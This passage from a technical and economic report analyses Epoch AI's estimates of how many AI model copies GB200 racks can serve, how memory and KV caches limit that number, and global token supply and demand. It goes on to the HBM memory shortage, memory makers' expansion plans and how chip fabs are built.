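Going from one user to 100 multiplies the rack's output by almost 100 and slows each user by only about 5%, because the rack has to read the weights however many users it serves. Output stops rising at about 870 users, when the rack can't do arithmetic any faster. Decoding alone wouldn't reach that limit in this example, but the rack also has to read 8,000 tokens of input for each user.

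At 25,000 tokens of input, the gain stops at about 130 users, because attention makes the reading much more expensive.

More than 870 copies can therefore run at once, but they share a fixed total output, so each user gets a slower answer. Epoch AI assumes that people will accept 35 tokens per second, roughly the speed of Kimi K2.6 on its developer's own service.

Epoch AI's cycle formula has a small inconsistency. Its 1.5 is the sum of 1 ms for prefill and 0.5 ms for decode arithmetic, but Epoch AI had just calculated the decode arithmetic as 0.3 ms. (It also describes the 0.3 ms as the time for each decoding step, which can't be right, because 1,000 steps would then take 300 ms per user and arithmetic would be the limit in decode.) The 0.5 may be a slip, because it matches the figure for reading the cache. With 0.3, the gain would stop at about 1,090 users and the rack's output would peak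 at around 770,000 tokens per second. The table and the 870 figure use Epoch AI's 0.5.

### From rated speeds to real ones

Epoch AI's full model adds other refinements, including speculative decoding, a technique for writing several tokens per step. Epoch AI gives the rack's output as 610,000 tokens per second in one place and 640,000 in another. The lower figure fits its uncalibrated world total of 36 billion tokens per second, assuming 27,000 GB200 racks at 610,000 each and 21,000 GB300 racks that each produce 50% more. The discrepancy has little effect on the conclusions because Epoch AI's final estimates use a calibrated figure of 400,000.

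Epoch AI calibrated the model against a public benchmark by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, using 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. In the best fit, the hardware reached 65% of its rated arithmetic speed and 30% of its rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 ms per step. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend sending data to each other. Before calibration, the model overestimated the measured speeds by a factor of five on average, though by less at high throughput.

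At 400,000 tokens per second, a rack could run about 11,400 copies writing 35 tokens per second each.

This may still be too optimistic. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* reports 4,594 tokens per second per GB200 chip in tests up to August 2026, with the same input and output lengths and 50 tokens per second for each user. SemiAnalysis prices these results per million total tokens, so the count presumably includes input tokens. If a ninth of the tokens are output, a full rack would produce about 37,000 output tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T*, which pools several versions of the model, reports 13,143 tokens per second per chip at the same speed for each user, or about 105,000 output tokens per second per rack. Epoch AI's figure is 4 to 11 times higher than these two estimates.

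Some of the gap comes from the faster service in the tests. Epoch AI also notes that even the highest-throughput Kimi tests used systems much smaller than a full rack, and larger systems can serve larger batches. But few operators could probably get 400,000 tokens per second out of a GB200 rack with the software available in mid-2026.

### When memory fills up

The calculation so far leaves out memory capacity. After loading Kimi K2.6, the rack has 12.9 TB left for KV caches. An 8,000-token session takes 280 MB, so the rack could hold about 46,000 of them. A 128,000-token session takes 4.5 GB, so the rack could hold about 2,900.

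The next table compares these capacities with the number of copies that Epoch AI's calibrated results imply. The last two rows are based on Epoch AI's world totals, with each GB300 rack counted as one and a half GB200 racks.

| Context length | Sessions that fit in memory | Copies writing at 35 tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 tokens | 46,000 | About 11,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 14,700 | About 2,900 |
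| 128,000 tokens | 2,900 | About 240 |

In Epoch AI's setting, arithmetic speed is the first limit at all three context lengths, and most of the memory stays empty. This result depends heavily on the simplifying assumption that every request is a single question with entirely new input. Under that assumption, a copy with a 128,000-token context has to read all 128,000 tokens before it writes 1,000.

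A coding agent might take a hundred turns on one task, adding a little to its context each time, and a server that keeps the cache only has to prefill the new part. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on several kinds of hardware. In the tests with the open model DeepSeek V4, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. On one server, 91% of the input was already cached in high-bandwidth memory.

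When nearly all of the input is cached, most of the prefill arithmetic disappears, and memory bandwidth becomes the limit. The same GB200 rack takes 23 ms to read all 13.4 TB of its memory once, even at the rated speed, so if the memory were full, no copy could write more than about 43 tokens per second. At Epoch AI's calibrated values, the rack could read only about 4.1 TB in the time available for each token at 35 tokens per second, which is enough for the weights and about 800 caches of 128,000 tokens each. This estimate is calculated from Epoch AI's figures and leaves out speculative decoding. Reusing the cache would therefore allow more than three times as many long-context copies as Epoch AI's totals imply.

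Memory capacity becomes the limit when many sessions are open but inactive. An agent that is waiting for a program to run uses no bandwidth, but its cache still takes up memory. In this example, the 2,900 sessions that fit in memory could all run at full speed if each spent only about a quarter of its time writing.

In tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro by Quilici and colleagues, an eight-chip B300 server kept about 43 million tokens in its caches while running 384 sessions. A B200 server, whose chips have two thirds as much memory, had room for only 22 million tokens and ran 196 sessions in the comparable test. The B300 server had about twice the room for caches because both servers had to hold the same weights, and all memory beyond that is available for more copies. If the model's roughly 1.6 trillion weights take half a byte each, they use about 0.8 TB, which leaves around 1.5 TB on the B300 server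 and 0.7 TB on the B200 server.

A server can also move caches to ordinary memory, which is slower and cheaper, and bring them back when an agent resumes. The B200 server got nearly 20% of its input that way. But on older H200 chips, Quilici and colleagues found that heavy use of ordinary memory led to unreasonable delays as the number of users grew.

*First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) provides the best direct count of concurrent agents. The benchmark replays coding tasks with an average input of about 27,000 tokens and adds agents until the system no longer meets a set speed. NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens per second, or about 4,100 for a 72-chip rack. Epoch AI's totals imply about 4,400 copies of Kimi K2.6 on a GB300 rack at 25,000 tokens. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, since the benchmark uses a different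 model, allows cache reuse and counts agents while they wait for tools.

On the same benchmark, the older H200 ran only 1.4 agents per chip, about a fortieth as many as the GB300. Some of that difference is due to tuning, because Nvidia submitted the GB300 configuration itself while Artificial Analysis set up the H200. Even so, a rack of 72 closely connected chips seems to have an advantage with very large models. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, so converting to them probably understates how many agents the newest racks can run.

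### More copies or faster copies

An operator can use the same chips to run many slow copies or a few fast ones. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a configuration in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the total output per chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Because each copy ran about ten times faster while total output fell to about a thirtieth, the chips ran about 1/300 as many copies.

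Even at moderate speeds, generating text faster for each user sharply reduces the number of users who can be served at once. In SemiAnalysis tests of Kimi on GB200 chips, going from 50 to 99 tokens per second per user reduced the number of simultaneous users from about 1,229 to 256.

The extreme case is TileRT, software that devotes a whole decoding server to a single user. On eight B200 chips, it generated 340 tokens per second for a request with 8,000 tokens of input. This is well below the theoretical limit, because eight B200s have enough bandwidth to read the model's active weights about 1,500 times per second at TileRT's 8-bit precision. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortfall to small delays in starting and coordinating each operation, which take up most of the time when no other users share them.

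The number of AI copies that run on fixed hardware depends partly on how fast the developer chooses to run each one. To maximize total output, a developer would run many slow copies. But if the work consists of steps that must be done in order, as in much of research, fewer, faster copies might finish sooner. Some customers already pay extra for fast modes, so at least some chips run fewer copies than they could.

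### Global supply and demand for tokens

Epoch AI multiplied its calibrated results by the number of GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025, as if all of them were running Kimi K2.6. The last column shows those totals divided by 35 tokens per second.

| Input length | Output tokens per second | Copies writing at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
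| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

Each copy here is a continuous stream of text from one particular model, so the number of copies doesn't convert directly into a number of digital workers. The totals leave out older Nvidia chips and other designers' chips, so they cover only about 40% of the world's AI computing power. But they don't subtract the computing power used for training, and the SemiAnalysis tests suggest that the first row could be several times too high. The last row is probably too low for real agents, which rarely process their whole context from scratch.

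Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold per year for a model of fixed size, the same rate as total arithmetic speed. Total memory bandwidth is growing faster, at 4.1-fold per year. Epoch AI suggests that capacity for long-context work could grow at the faster rate for a while because that work depends more on memory, but there is almost no difference in its own model.

Demand for tokens is much harder to estimate. Google has said it processes 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, a figure that probably includes input tokens. At eight input tokens for each output token, that would be about 130 million output tokens per second. Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimates that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second. The racks could handle all of this traffic at the two shorter input lengths, even if every request went to a trillion-parameter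 model. Google's total and the total for all providers have both been growing roughly tenfold per year.

Epoch AI also asked what would happen if other software engineers used AI as heavily as those at the biggest technology companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about a million output tokens per employee per day, assuming 25 input tokens for each output token. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. If that share of engineers worldwide used AI at Meta's average rate, they would need about 200 million output tokens per second. At Apple's limit, they would need about 4 billion.

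If demand grows tenfold per year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply roughly triples each year. Starting from the high estimate of 4 billion, demand would overtake the 8,000-token supply in about a year and a half and the 25,000-token supply in under five months. At 128,000 tokens, demand would already be eight times supply. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage is likely soon, if it hasn't already begun, and notes that Anthropic has cut usage limits at peak hours.

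The conclusion is plausible, but the numbers behind it are weak. Apple's $300 is a spending limit, and probably few engineers reach it every day. Many of the tokens that Google counts may come from models far smaller than Kimi K2.6, which would need much less hardware. Some of the growth in usage also reflects falling prices, whereas Epoch AI wants to know how demand would grow at a constant price and model size. And because agents reuse their context, most of their input tokens require far less computation than new ones. If agents account for much of the tenfold growth in tokens, the load on the chips has grown more slowly than the token counts.

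A shortage wouldn't necessarily price ordinary users out of AI. Epoch AI expects rising prices to push them towards smaller models, which are improving quickly enough to catch up with today's best ones. The largest models would be used for work that justifies their cost, such as programming.

### Fitting more copies on the same chips

Engineers can also run more copies without adding chips, and in 2026 they have made the most progress on shrinking the KV cache. Kimi K2.6 already compresses its cache with multi-head latent attention, which stores one short summary per token in each layer instead of the full keys and values. Decoding then takes three to four times as much attention arithmetic, but this slows the model little when bandwidth is the limit.

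The DeepSeek-V4 models reduce cache memory much further. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, their cache for a million tokens needs about 2% of the memory that a common design would. That comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, since DeepSeek's earlier models had already moved away from that design. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* gives a more useful comparison with V4-Pro's predecessor, V3.2. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% of V3.2's cache memory and 27% of its operations per token.

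Kimi K3, a later model from the same developer as K2.6, keeps a fixed-size record of the context in 69 of its 93 layers, however long the conversation gets. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that a million-token session needs about 24 GiB of cache, against about 2.5 TiB if all the layers used ordinary attention. The estimate assumes some dimensions that the developer hasn't published. At half a byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would leave about 12 TB free on a GB200 rack, enough for roughly 460 such sessions, compared with four if all the layers used ordinary attention. The saving depends on the session's length, and below about 8,000 tokens the fixed-size record is larger than the part of the cache that grows.

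Storing numbers less precisely reduces both the memory and the bandwidth each copy needs, because halving the bits halves the data. Epoch AI's example assumes 4-bit weights, so its totals include much of that gain, but it keeps the cache at 8 bits. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that stores its main cache at 4 bits and shares it between layers.

Most large models are now *sparse*, meaning they use only a small part of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion of its 552 billion main parameters to write a token and only 8 billion to read one, since most of the input passes through just half of the layers. Sparsity saves a great deal of arithmetic but no memory capacity, because the next token may need any of the weights. With a large batch, it also saves little memory bandwidth, because the users' tokens together use almost all of the weights at every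 step.

Speculative decoding uses a small draft model to predict the next few tokens. The main model checks these predictions in one pass, and each correct one saves a full read of the weights and the cache. Epoch AI estimates that good implementations triple decoding speed and raise total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2. The technique raises throughput only when memory bandwidth is the limit, because checking the predictions takes extra arithmetic.

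The gains from these methods therefore don't simply multiply. An operator answering short, new questions would gain little from a smaller cache, because arithmetic is the limit for that work. Sparser models would help more. For long-running agents, a smaller cache could allow several times as many copies.

Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, report that early samples of Nvidia's next rack did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as a GB200 rack on an older DeepSeek model. Nvidia claims that the new rack has up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack on coding agents. SemiAnalysis has not yet reviewed that figure, which Nvidia measured itself at 160 tokens per second per user, a speed that forces older racks to run small batches.

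Developers may also use the memory they save to run larger models. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many weights as K2.6 and, as Quilici and colleagues note, doesn't fit on a single eight-chip B200 server. Each additional copy needs little extra memory because K3's cache is small, but an operator must first have enough memory to load the model.

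## The components of an AI chip and the memory shortage

Memory limits how many copies a rack can run, and it now also limits how many racks manufacturers can build. A leading AI chip needs three inputs that only a few companies can supply: logic dies that do the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the advanced packaging that joins the two. Packaging was the scarcest of the three in late 2024, but by the second half of 2025 memory was the scarcest. In 2026 the memory shortage spread to the memory used in phones, laptops and cars.

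### How the parts fit together

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory that phones and computers also use. The manufacturer etches thousands of holes into each memory die, fills them with copper, and grinds the die thin enough for the copper to reach both sides. It then bonds eight or twelve of these dies in a stack on a base die, which connects them to the outside. Data travels up and down the copper columns, so one stack can have 1,024 data connections or more. A chip of DDR5, the current standard for ordinary PC and server memory, has at most 16.

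Tall stacks are hard to make because one bad die can ruin the whole stack. If each die had a 98% chance of working and surviving the bonding, only about 78% of twelve-die stacks would work. Nvidia's B300 uses eight of these stacks, so it has 96 memory dies beside its two processor dies.

TSMC's CoWoS process then joins the stacks to the processor dies. Epoch AI estimates that the older version of this process has a yield of 95 to 99%. The version that Nvidia uses for its two-die Blackwell chips has a lower yield. When a package fails, the manufacturer loses both the processor dies and the memory in it.

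A designer can't make up for missing memory with extra processor dies, so the scarcest input determines the number of finished chips:

chips = the smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM ÷ HBM per chip) and (packages)

Suppose a designer has enough dies for 1.2 million chips, packaging for 1 million and memory for 800,000. It can finish only 800,000 chips, and the remaining dies have to wait. It could finish more chips by putting less memory on each. For example, 100 million GB is enough for 1.25 million H100s with 80 GB each, or about 350,000 B300s with 288 GB each. But the total memory is the same either way, so there is roughly the same room for models and their contexts.

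### How the bottleneck moved from packaging to memory

Epoch AI estimated what share of each component went to the four largest US designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It calculated the wafers, memory and packaging needed from chip sales, and dated their use eight to ten weeks before the sales because components go into a chip well before it is sold. It then divided the amount of each component used by an estimate of its total supply.

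The table also includes Epoch AI's estimates of what each component contributes to the cost of making the chips.

| Component | Four designers' share of supply, 2025 | Share of component cost, early 2024 | Share of component cost, late 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HBM | About 90% | 52% | 63% |
| Advanced packaging | About 87% | 19% | 15% |
| Advanced logic (3 to 5 nm) | 10 to 12% | 14% | 13% |
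| Other parts | No estimate | 15% | About 10% |

These numbers are uncertain because the companies don't publish most of the underlying data. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, for example, so Epoch AI interpolates between analysts' year-end figures. Memory's share of the cost in late 2025 could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if the errors in the component prices all pushed it in the same direction. Epoch AI also measures HBM in dollars, so if the US designers buy newer and more expensive memory than other customers, their share of the gigabytes is somewhat lower than 90%.

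Epoch AI gives two figures for the share of packaging supply that the four designers used. The figure is over 90% in its analysis of 2025 as a whole and 80 to 85% on the page introducing its component explorer.

The higher figure is for chips sold in 2025, which were packaged between about November 2024 and November 2025. Supply was tightest early in that period, when the four designers took 98% of it in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. The lower figure is for the rest of 2025, when their share was 83 to 86%. Timing doesn't quite explain the whole gap, because weighting the quarterly shares by TSMC's estimated capacity gives about 89% for the twelve months from November 2024. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the two calculations treat unfinished chips in inventory.

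Packaging became less scarce because TSMC quickly expanded its packaging capacity, from about 14,500 wafers per month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Analysts expect 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026.

The four designers took a growing share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), from 64–68% in 2024 to nearly all of it in the second half of 2025. Much of the increase came from newer chips that carry more memory. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in a year, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the whole market roughly doubled, from $18 billion to $35 billion.

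US export controls also contributed. Chinese companies were major buyers of HBM in 2024, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, in December 2024. The United States restricted these sales that month, which largely closed the Chinese market. According to Epoch AI's figures, buyers other than the four US designers spent about $6 billion on HBM in 2024 and about $3.5 billion in 2025. The controls therefore shifted a good deal of memory from Chinese AI chips to American ones.

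Export controls also left some memory in unsold chips. Nvidia wrote off an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 H20 chips after new restrictions in April 2025. At the end of that year, it reportedly had 700,000 H200 chips in stock, which it probably intended to sell to Chinese customers once it had permission. At 141 GB each, those H200s held as much memory as about 340,000 B300s.

The four designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

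### Why logic may be next

Logic was easier to get in 2024 and 2025 because AI chips used only a small share of the supply. With 45 working dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 97%, a million single-die chips need about 23,000 wafers. The world produced about 1.1 million wafers at 3 to 5 nm in the last quarter of 2025. Most of the advanced wafers went into phones, PCs and networking equipment, and Apple probably used more 3 nm wafers than the four AI designers combined.

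The fabs were still busy, but an AI company that wanted more wafers could outbid other customers. Logic is only 13% of the component cost, so paying 50% more for wafers would raise the total by 6 or 7%. Paying 50% more for memory would raise it by over 30%. Outbidding phone makers also wouldn't get an AI company much more HBM, because phone makers hardly buy any.

Outbidding other customers for wafers gets harder as AI chips move to 3 nm. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use TSMC's 5 nm family of processes, and its Rubin chips use 3 nm, where there is less capacity. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 3.8 million advanced wafers in 2025, of which 1.4 million were 3 nm. If the four designers had needed 3 nm for all of their chips that year, they would have used about 27% of the 3 nm supply. If they then doubled their orders, they would need over half, leaving far fewer other customers to outbid.

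Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, also counts logic among the main limits, together with memory and power (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*). An H100 costs about $1.40 per hour to own and run over five years, but he has seen AI companies sign two- to three-year deals at up to $2.40 per hour for H100s that were already in use. If new chips were plentiful, these older ones would be getting cheaper to rent. High rents give owners a reason to keep running them, so the stock of working chips shrinks more slowly.

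### What HBM takes from phones and PCs

A gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of DDR5, according to Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends*, a specialist blog article. The extra connections and copper columns take up space on each die, and makers lose good dies in stacks that fail.

At that ratio, the 288 GB in one B300 uses the same wafer area as about 860 GB of DDR5, enough for 54 laptops with 16 GB each. The memory in a rack of 72 B300s uses the wafer area of the memory in about 3,900 such laptops. If a memory maker moves a tenth of its wafers from DDR5 to HBM, its total output in gigabytes falls by almost 7%.

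SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron all acknowledge that they favour HBM, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* by the policy institute CSIS. Samsung and others have also stopped making some older types of memory, and Micron has closed Crucial, its consumer brand.

The shortage raised memory prices sharply. Buyers with contracts paid $48 for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip in September 2026, up from $8.70 eleven months earlier (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). A laptop with 16 GB of memory needs eight of these chips, so at those prices the cost of its memory rose from about $70 to $384.

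Large manufacturers with long-term contracts may pay less for memory, but their customers still face higher prices. Apple raised MacBook prices by $100 to $500, and an Xbox costs a third more than it did a year ago, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. The market research firm IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by 16.7% in 2026.

AI companies usually outbid other buyers, but prices have risen for them too. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI server buyers face surprise price hikes after signing contracts* reports that Dell, Lenovo and other server makers have demanded up to 45% more for AI servers that customers had already ordered. The trading firm XTX is suing Dell over a $549 million order, alleging that Dell later asked for at least $62 million more.

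Ordinary memory has become so expensive that HBM is less clearly the better product to make. Epoch AI estimates that an H200's components cost $3,480. If about 60% of that was memory, HBM cost around $15 per gigabyte in 2025. At $48 per chip, DDR5 costs $24 per gigabyte, and each gigabyte needs a third of the wafer area that HBM does. Unless HBM prices have also risen a lot, a memory maker could earn more by switching some lines back to DDR5. Long-term contracts and the wish to keep Nvidia as a customer are probably strong reasons not to, but AI companies can't assume that memory makers will always give HBM priority when they allocate wafers.

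There is also a limit to how much HBM production can grow by taking wafers from other kinds of DRAM. If HBM uses a quarter of all DRAM wafers, for example, production can at most quadruple this way, and that would leave no DRAM for phones or other products. After that, it can grow only as fast as makers add wafers or fit more gigabytes on each one.

### What the suppliers plan

The market tracker TrendForce estimates 2026 capital spending by the three big memory makers at about $20 billion for Samsung, $20.5 billion for SK Hynix and $13.5 billion for Micron. According to Borecraft, much of this pays for HBM equipment and newer manufacturing processes in existing plants, so their output in gigabytes grows by only about 15% a year.

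Most of the new plants will start producing in 2027 or 2028. SK Hynix's new M15X line begins at only 10,000 wafers per month. Samsung is adding a much larger line at its P4 plant, which should reach 100,000 to 120,000 wafers per month by early 2027. Much of that will probably go into HBM, according to Borecraft's *Samsung’s P4 HBM pivot tightens the 2027 DRAM crunch*. Samsung's next plant, P5, should follow in 2028. Micron plans to move equipment into its new factory in Hiroshima, Japan, in the second half of 2028, so the factory can contribute little before 2029.

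Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50% from 2026 to 2028, over six months sooner than it previously forecast. Chinese makers account for part of this. CXMT already makes DDR5, though Tom's Hardware's *Electronics manufacturers set up memory 'war rooms'* notes that its chips perform worse than its rivals' and cost about as much. Other newcomers would have to license many patents and learn to manufacture at scale, so they are unlikely to relieve the shortage soon.

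Buyers are trying to reserve the available memory supply. *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity* (Han, 2026) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix have each committed about 70% of their capacity to long-term agreements, and Micron about 60%. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) gives a figure for SK Hynix of more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, while Hindustan Times reports that the company has sold out through 2029. These figures may measure different things, since a company can promise output to customers before signing a contract.

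Even buyers with contracts don't always get the memory they need. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, complained in November 2026 that his company had contracts but couldn't get enough volume and had to pay 30 to 50% more on the open market.

### Where the 60% figure comes from

In April 2026, several outlets reported that memory makers would meet only 60% of demand by the end of 2027, but they disagreed about which kind of memory the figure covered. Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, applied it to HBM, while Chee (2026), in *Memory Makers Only Expect To Meet 60% Of Demand By End 2027*, applied it to memory in general.

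Both cite a Nikkei Asia article. Mujtaba's *Memory Makers Will Only Meet 60% of DRAM Demand Through 2027* quotes the article's statement that the top US and South Korean suppliers are raising DRAM production "at a pace that will meet only about 60% of demand". The figure therefore covers all DRAM, of which HBM is only one part.

The 60% figure may also be less alarming than it sounds. The same reports say that DRAM production would need to grow by 12% a year and that makers are on course for 7.5%. Since 7.5 is 62.5% of 12, the 60% probably compares the planned *increase* in output with the increase that the market needs. ZDNet Korea's *메모리 대란, 최소 2027년까지 계속된다* (2026) likewise describes the three makers' expansion as about 60% of demand.

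If supply covered only 60% of demand, makers would have to raise output by two thirds to close the gap, and growth of 12% a year would be far too slow. If supply and demand started level and output then grew by 7.5% a year instead of 12%, supply would be only about 8% short after two years. Supply and demand were not level in 2026, so the real shortfall is probably between 8% and 40%.

Other estimates do point to a large gap. Kim Dong-won, head of research at KB Securities, expects DRAM demand to grow by 25% in 2027 and supply by 18%, and expects makers to meet about 70% of their major customers' demand. EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026) reports that Micron's customers in Japan are getting about half of what they ask for.

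Customers may order more than they need, though. A company that needs 100 units and expects to get half of any order might order 100 from each of two suppliers. If both deliver 50, the company has all it needs, but each supplier records that it met only half the demand. Counterpoint Research warns of such double ordering for server memory. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of it there is, so order books are a poor guide to the size of the shortage.

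### Shortage until 2030 or glut by 2028

SK Hynix expects memory demand to exceed supply through 2030, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). Chen doesn't expect supply and demand to balance before the second half of 2028. *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27* (Hwang, 2026) also gives 2028 as the likely turning point, because new plants will be increasing production by then.

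Other forecasts are more bearish. *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between memory supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and thinks the market could shrink in 2029. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors who worry that memory makers are already building too much capacity.

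SK Hynix and Team Group both profit when buyers believe memory will stay scarce, because worried buyers sign longer contracts at higher prices. SK Hynix's revenue reached a record $78.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company's forecast could still be right, and it knows its own order book better than anyone. But Sigmaintell and Counterpoint Research have less at stake, and both expect the shortage to ease sooner.

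Kim's figures imply that supply met about 74% of demand in 2026. If capacity grows by 50% by 2028, as Counterpoint Research expects, supply will catch up only if demand grows by no more than about 11% over those two years. At Kim's rate of 25% a year, demand would grow by 56%, and the gap would be slightly wider in 2028 than in 2026, so a glut by then would require a sharp slowdown in AI spending. If double ordering has inflated the measured gap, a milder slowdown would be enough, because buyers would cancel duplicate orders once they stopped fearing a shortage.

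Sudden reversals like this have happened before. TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?* reports that the industry had 31 weeks' worth of unsold memory in early 2023. Conditions were back to normal in 2024, and a severe shortage followed.

The memory market goes through booms and busts because new plants take at least two years to build. When prices are high, every maker has a reason to expand, and the extra supply from all of them arrives at about the same time. One company's DDR5 is a close substitute for another's, so the price falls for everyone. Makers keep their plants running anyway, because most of the cost is in the buildings and machines, which they have already paid for. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School has warned that memory booms have always ended once the new supply arrived.

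A memory maker deciding in 2026 whether to build a plant has to guess the price of memory in 2028 or later. If the price of a DDR5 chip fell from $48 back to $8.70, the plant would earn less than a fifth of the revenue its owner might have hoped for. One memory executive quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) said that makers were wary of building too much because the new capacity could end up idle. It is rational for them to build less than their customers want, because they lose some sales but get a high price for the rest, whereas building too much can lose them money for years.

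TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* argues that HBM is making the memory market less cyclical because most HBM isn't a commodity. Buyers choose it for a particular chip and can't easily switch suppliers. But Samsung's P4 plant can use the same process to make dies for either HBM or premium DDR5. If AI companies cut their HBM orders, Samsung could use those wafers for DDR5 and get about three times as many gigabytes from each, which would quickly spread the collapse in HBM demand to the rest of the memory market.

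The new contracts probably do more to reduce the risk of building factories. Peter Lee, an analyst at Citi, reports that memory makers now want binding agreements of up to five years, in which customers pay 25 to 30% in advance or share the cost of new factories. Some customers have offered to buy EUV machines for SK Hynix. Elon Musk reportedly offered to guarantee the financing of new Samsung plants, and Samsung's chairman replied that everyone else had made the same offer.

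With so many customers offering money, funding is probably no longer the main obstacle to expansion. The makers still have to build the plants and would own any capacity left over when the contracts end.

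## How a chip plant is built and brought to full output

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the company's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. Customers' money can't shorten this by much. Some of the time goes on permits, concrete and pipes, as with any large factory. The rest goes on getting the process to work, because a fully equipped fab may still produce few good chips at first.

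### A wafer's route through the fab

A chip's transistors sit at the bottom, in the silicon itself, with more than a dozen layers of metal wiring above them. The fab builds this structure one patterned layer at a time, and the cycle is much the same for each layer:

1. A deposition machine covers the wafer with a thin film of insulator, metal or other material, sometimes only a few atoms thick.
2. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it.
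3. A lithography machine projects the pattern for that layer onto the photoresist, and a developer washes away the parts that the light has made soluble.
4. An etching machine removes the film wherever the photoresist no longer protects it.
5. For the transistor layers, an implanter fires atoms such as boron or phosphorus into the silicon to change how it conducts. Heating then repairs the damage to the crystal.
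6. A polishing machine grinds the surface flat, because the next pattern would be out of focus on an uneven one.

Not every layer needs every step, and the wafer is cleaned and measured many times in between. If a leading-edge chip has about 80 patterned layers and each takes a day to a day and a half, including time waiting for machines, the wafer spends 80 to 120 days in the fab. TSMC's accounts are roughly consistent with this. The company held 87 days of inventory in mid-2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and much of a chipmaker's inventory is unfinished wafers.

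A fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month and spends 100 days on each has about 100,000 wafers in progress. A fault in an early step might not show up until the final electrical tests, by which time tens of thousands of wafers could have gone through the same machine. This is why fabs measure wafers so often during production.

Long routes also require extremely reliable steps. If each of 1,000 steps had a 99.9% chance of leaving a die undamaged, only 37% of dies would survive all of them. At 99.99% per step, about 90% would.

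When the last layer is done, a testing machine touches fine needles to the contacts on each die and records which dies work. The wafer then goes to another plant, or another part of the same site, for cutting and packaging.

### Choosing a site and getting permission

A fab needs a site that can supply large amounts of water and electricity. A modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day, and a leading-edge fab can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* by VerWey (2021) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The fab has to purify the water much further than a city would, because traces of minerals or bacteria can ruin a wafer. The power also has to be steady. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, chip factories there stopped for several weeks, and Samsung alone lost over $270 million.

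VerWey also lists low seismic activity as a requirement, since the machines are sensitive to vibration. But Taiwan and Japan have frequent earthquakes and some of the world's most advanced fabs, so builders can evidently design plants for earthquake-prone sites.

Permits can take as long as construction. A presidential advisory council found in 2017 that permits for larger US fabs can take 12 to 18 months, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. A full federal environmental review can take much longer. VerWey reported an average of 4.5 years across 1,276 reviews of all kinds of projects, and warned that federal subsidies could make fabs subject to these reviews. The United States has since exempted some fabs.

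Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, has published estimates for several regions. The table shows these estimates as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

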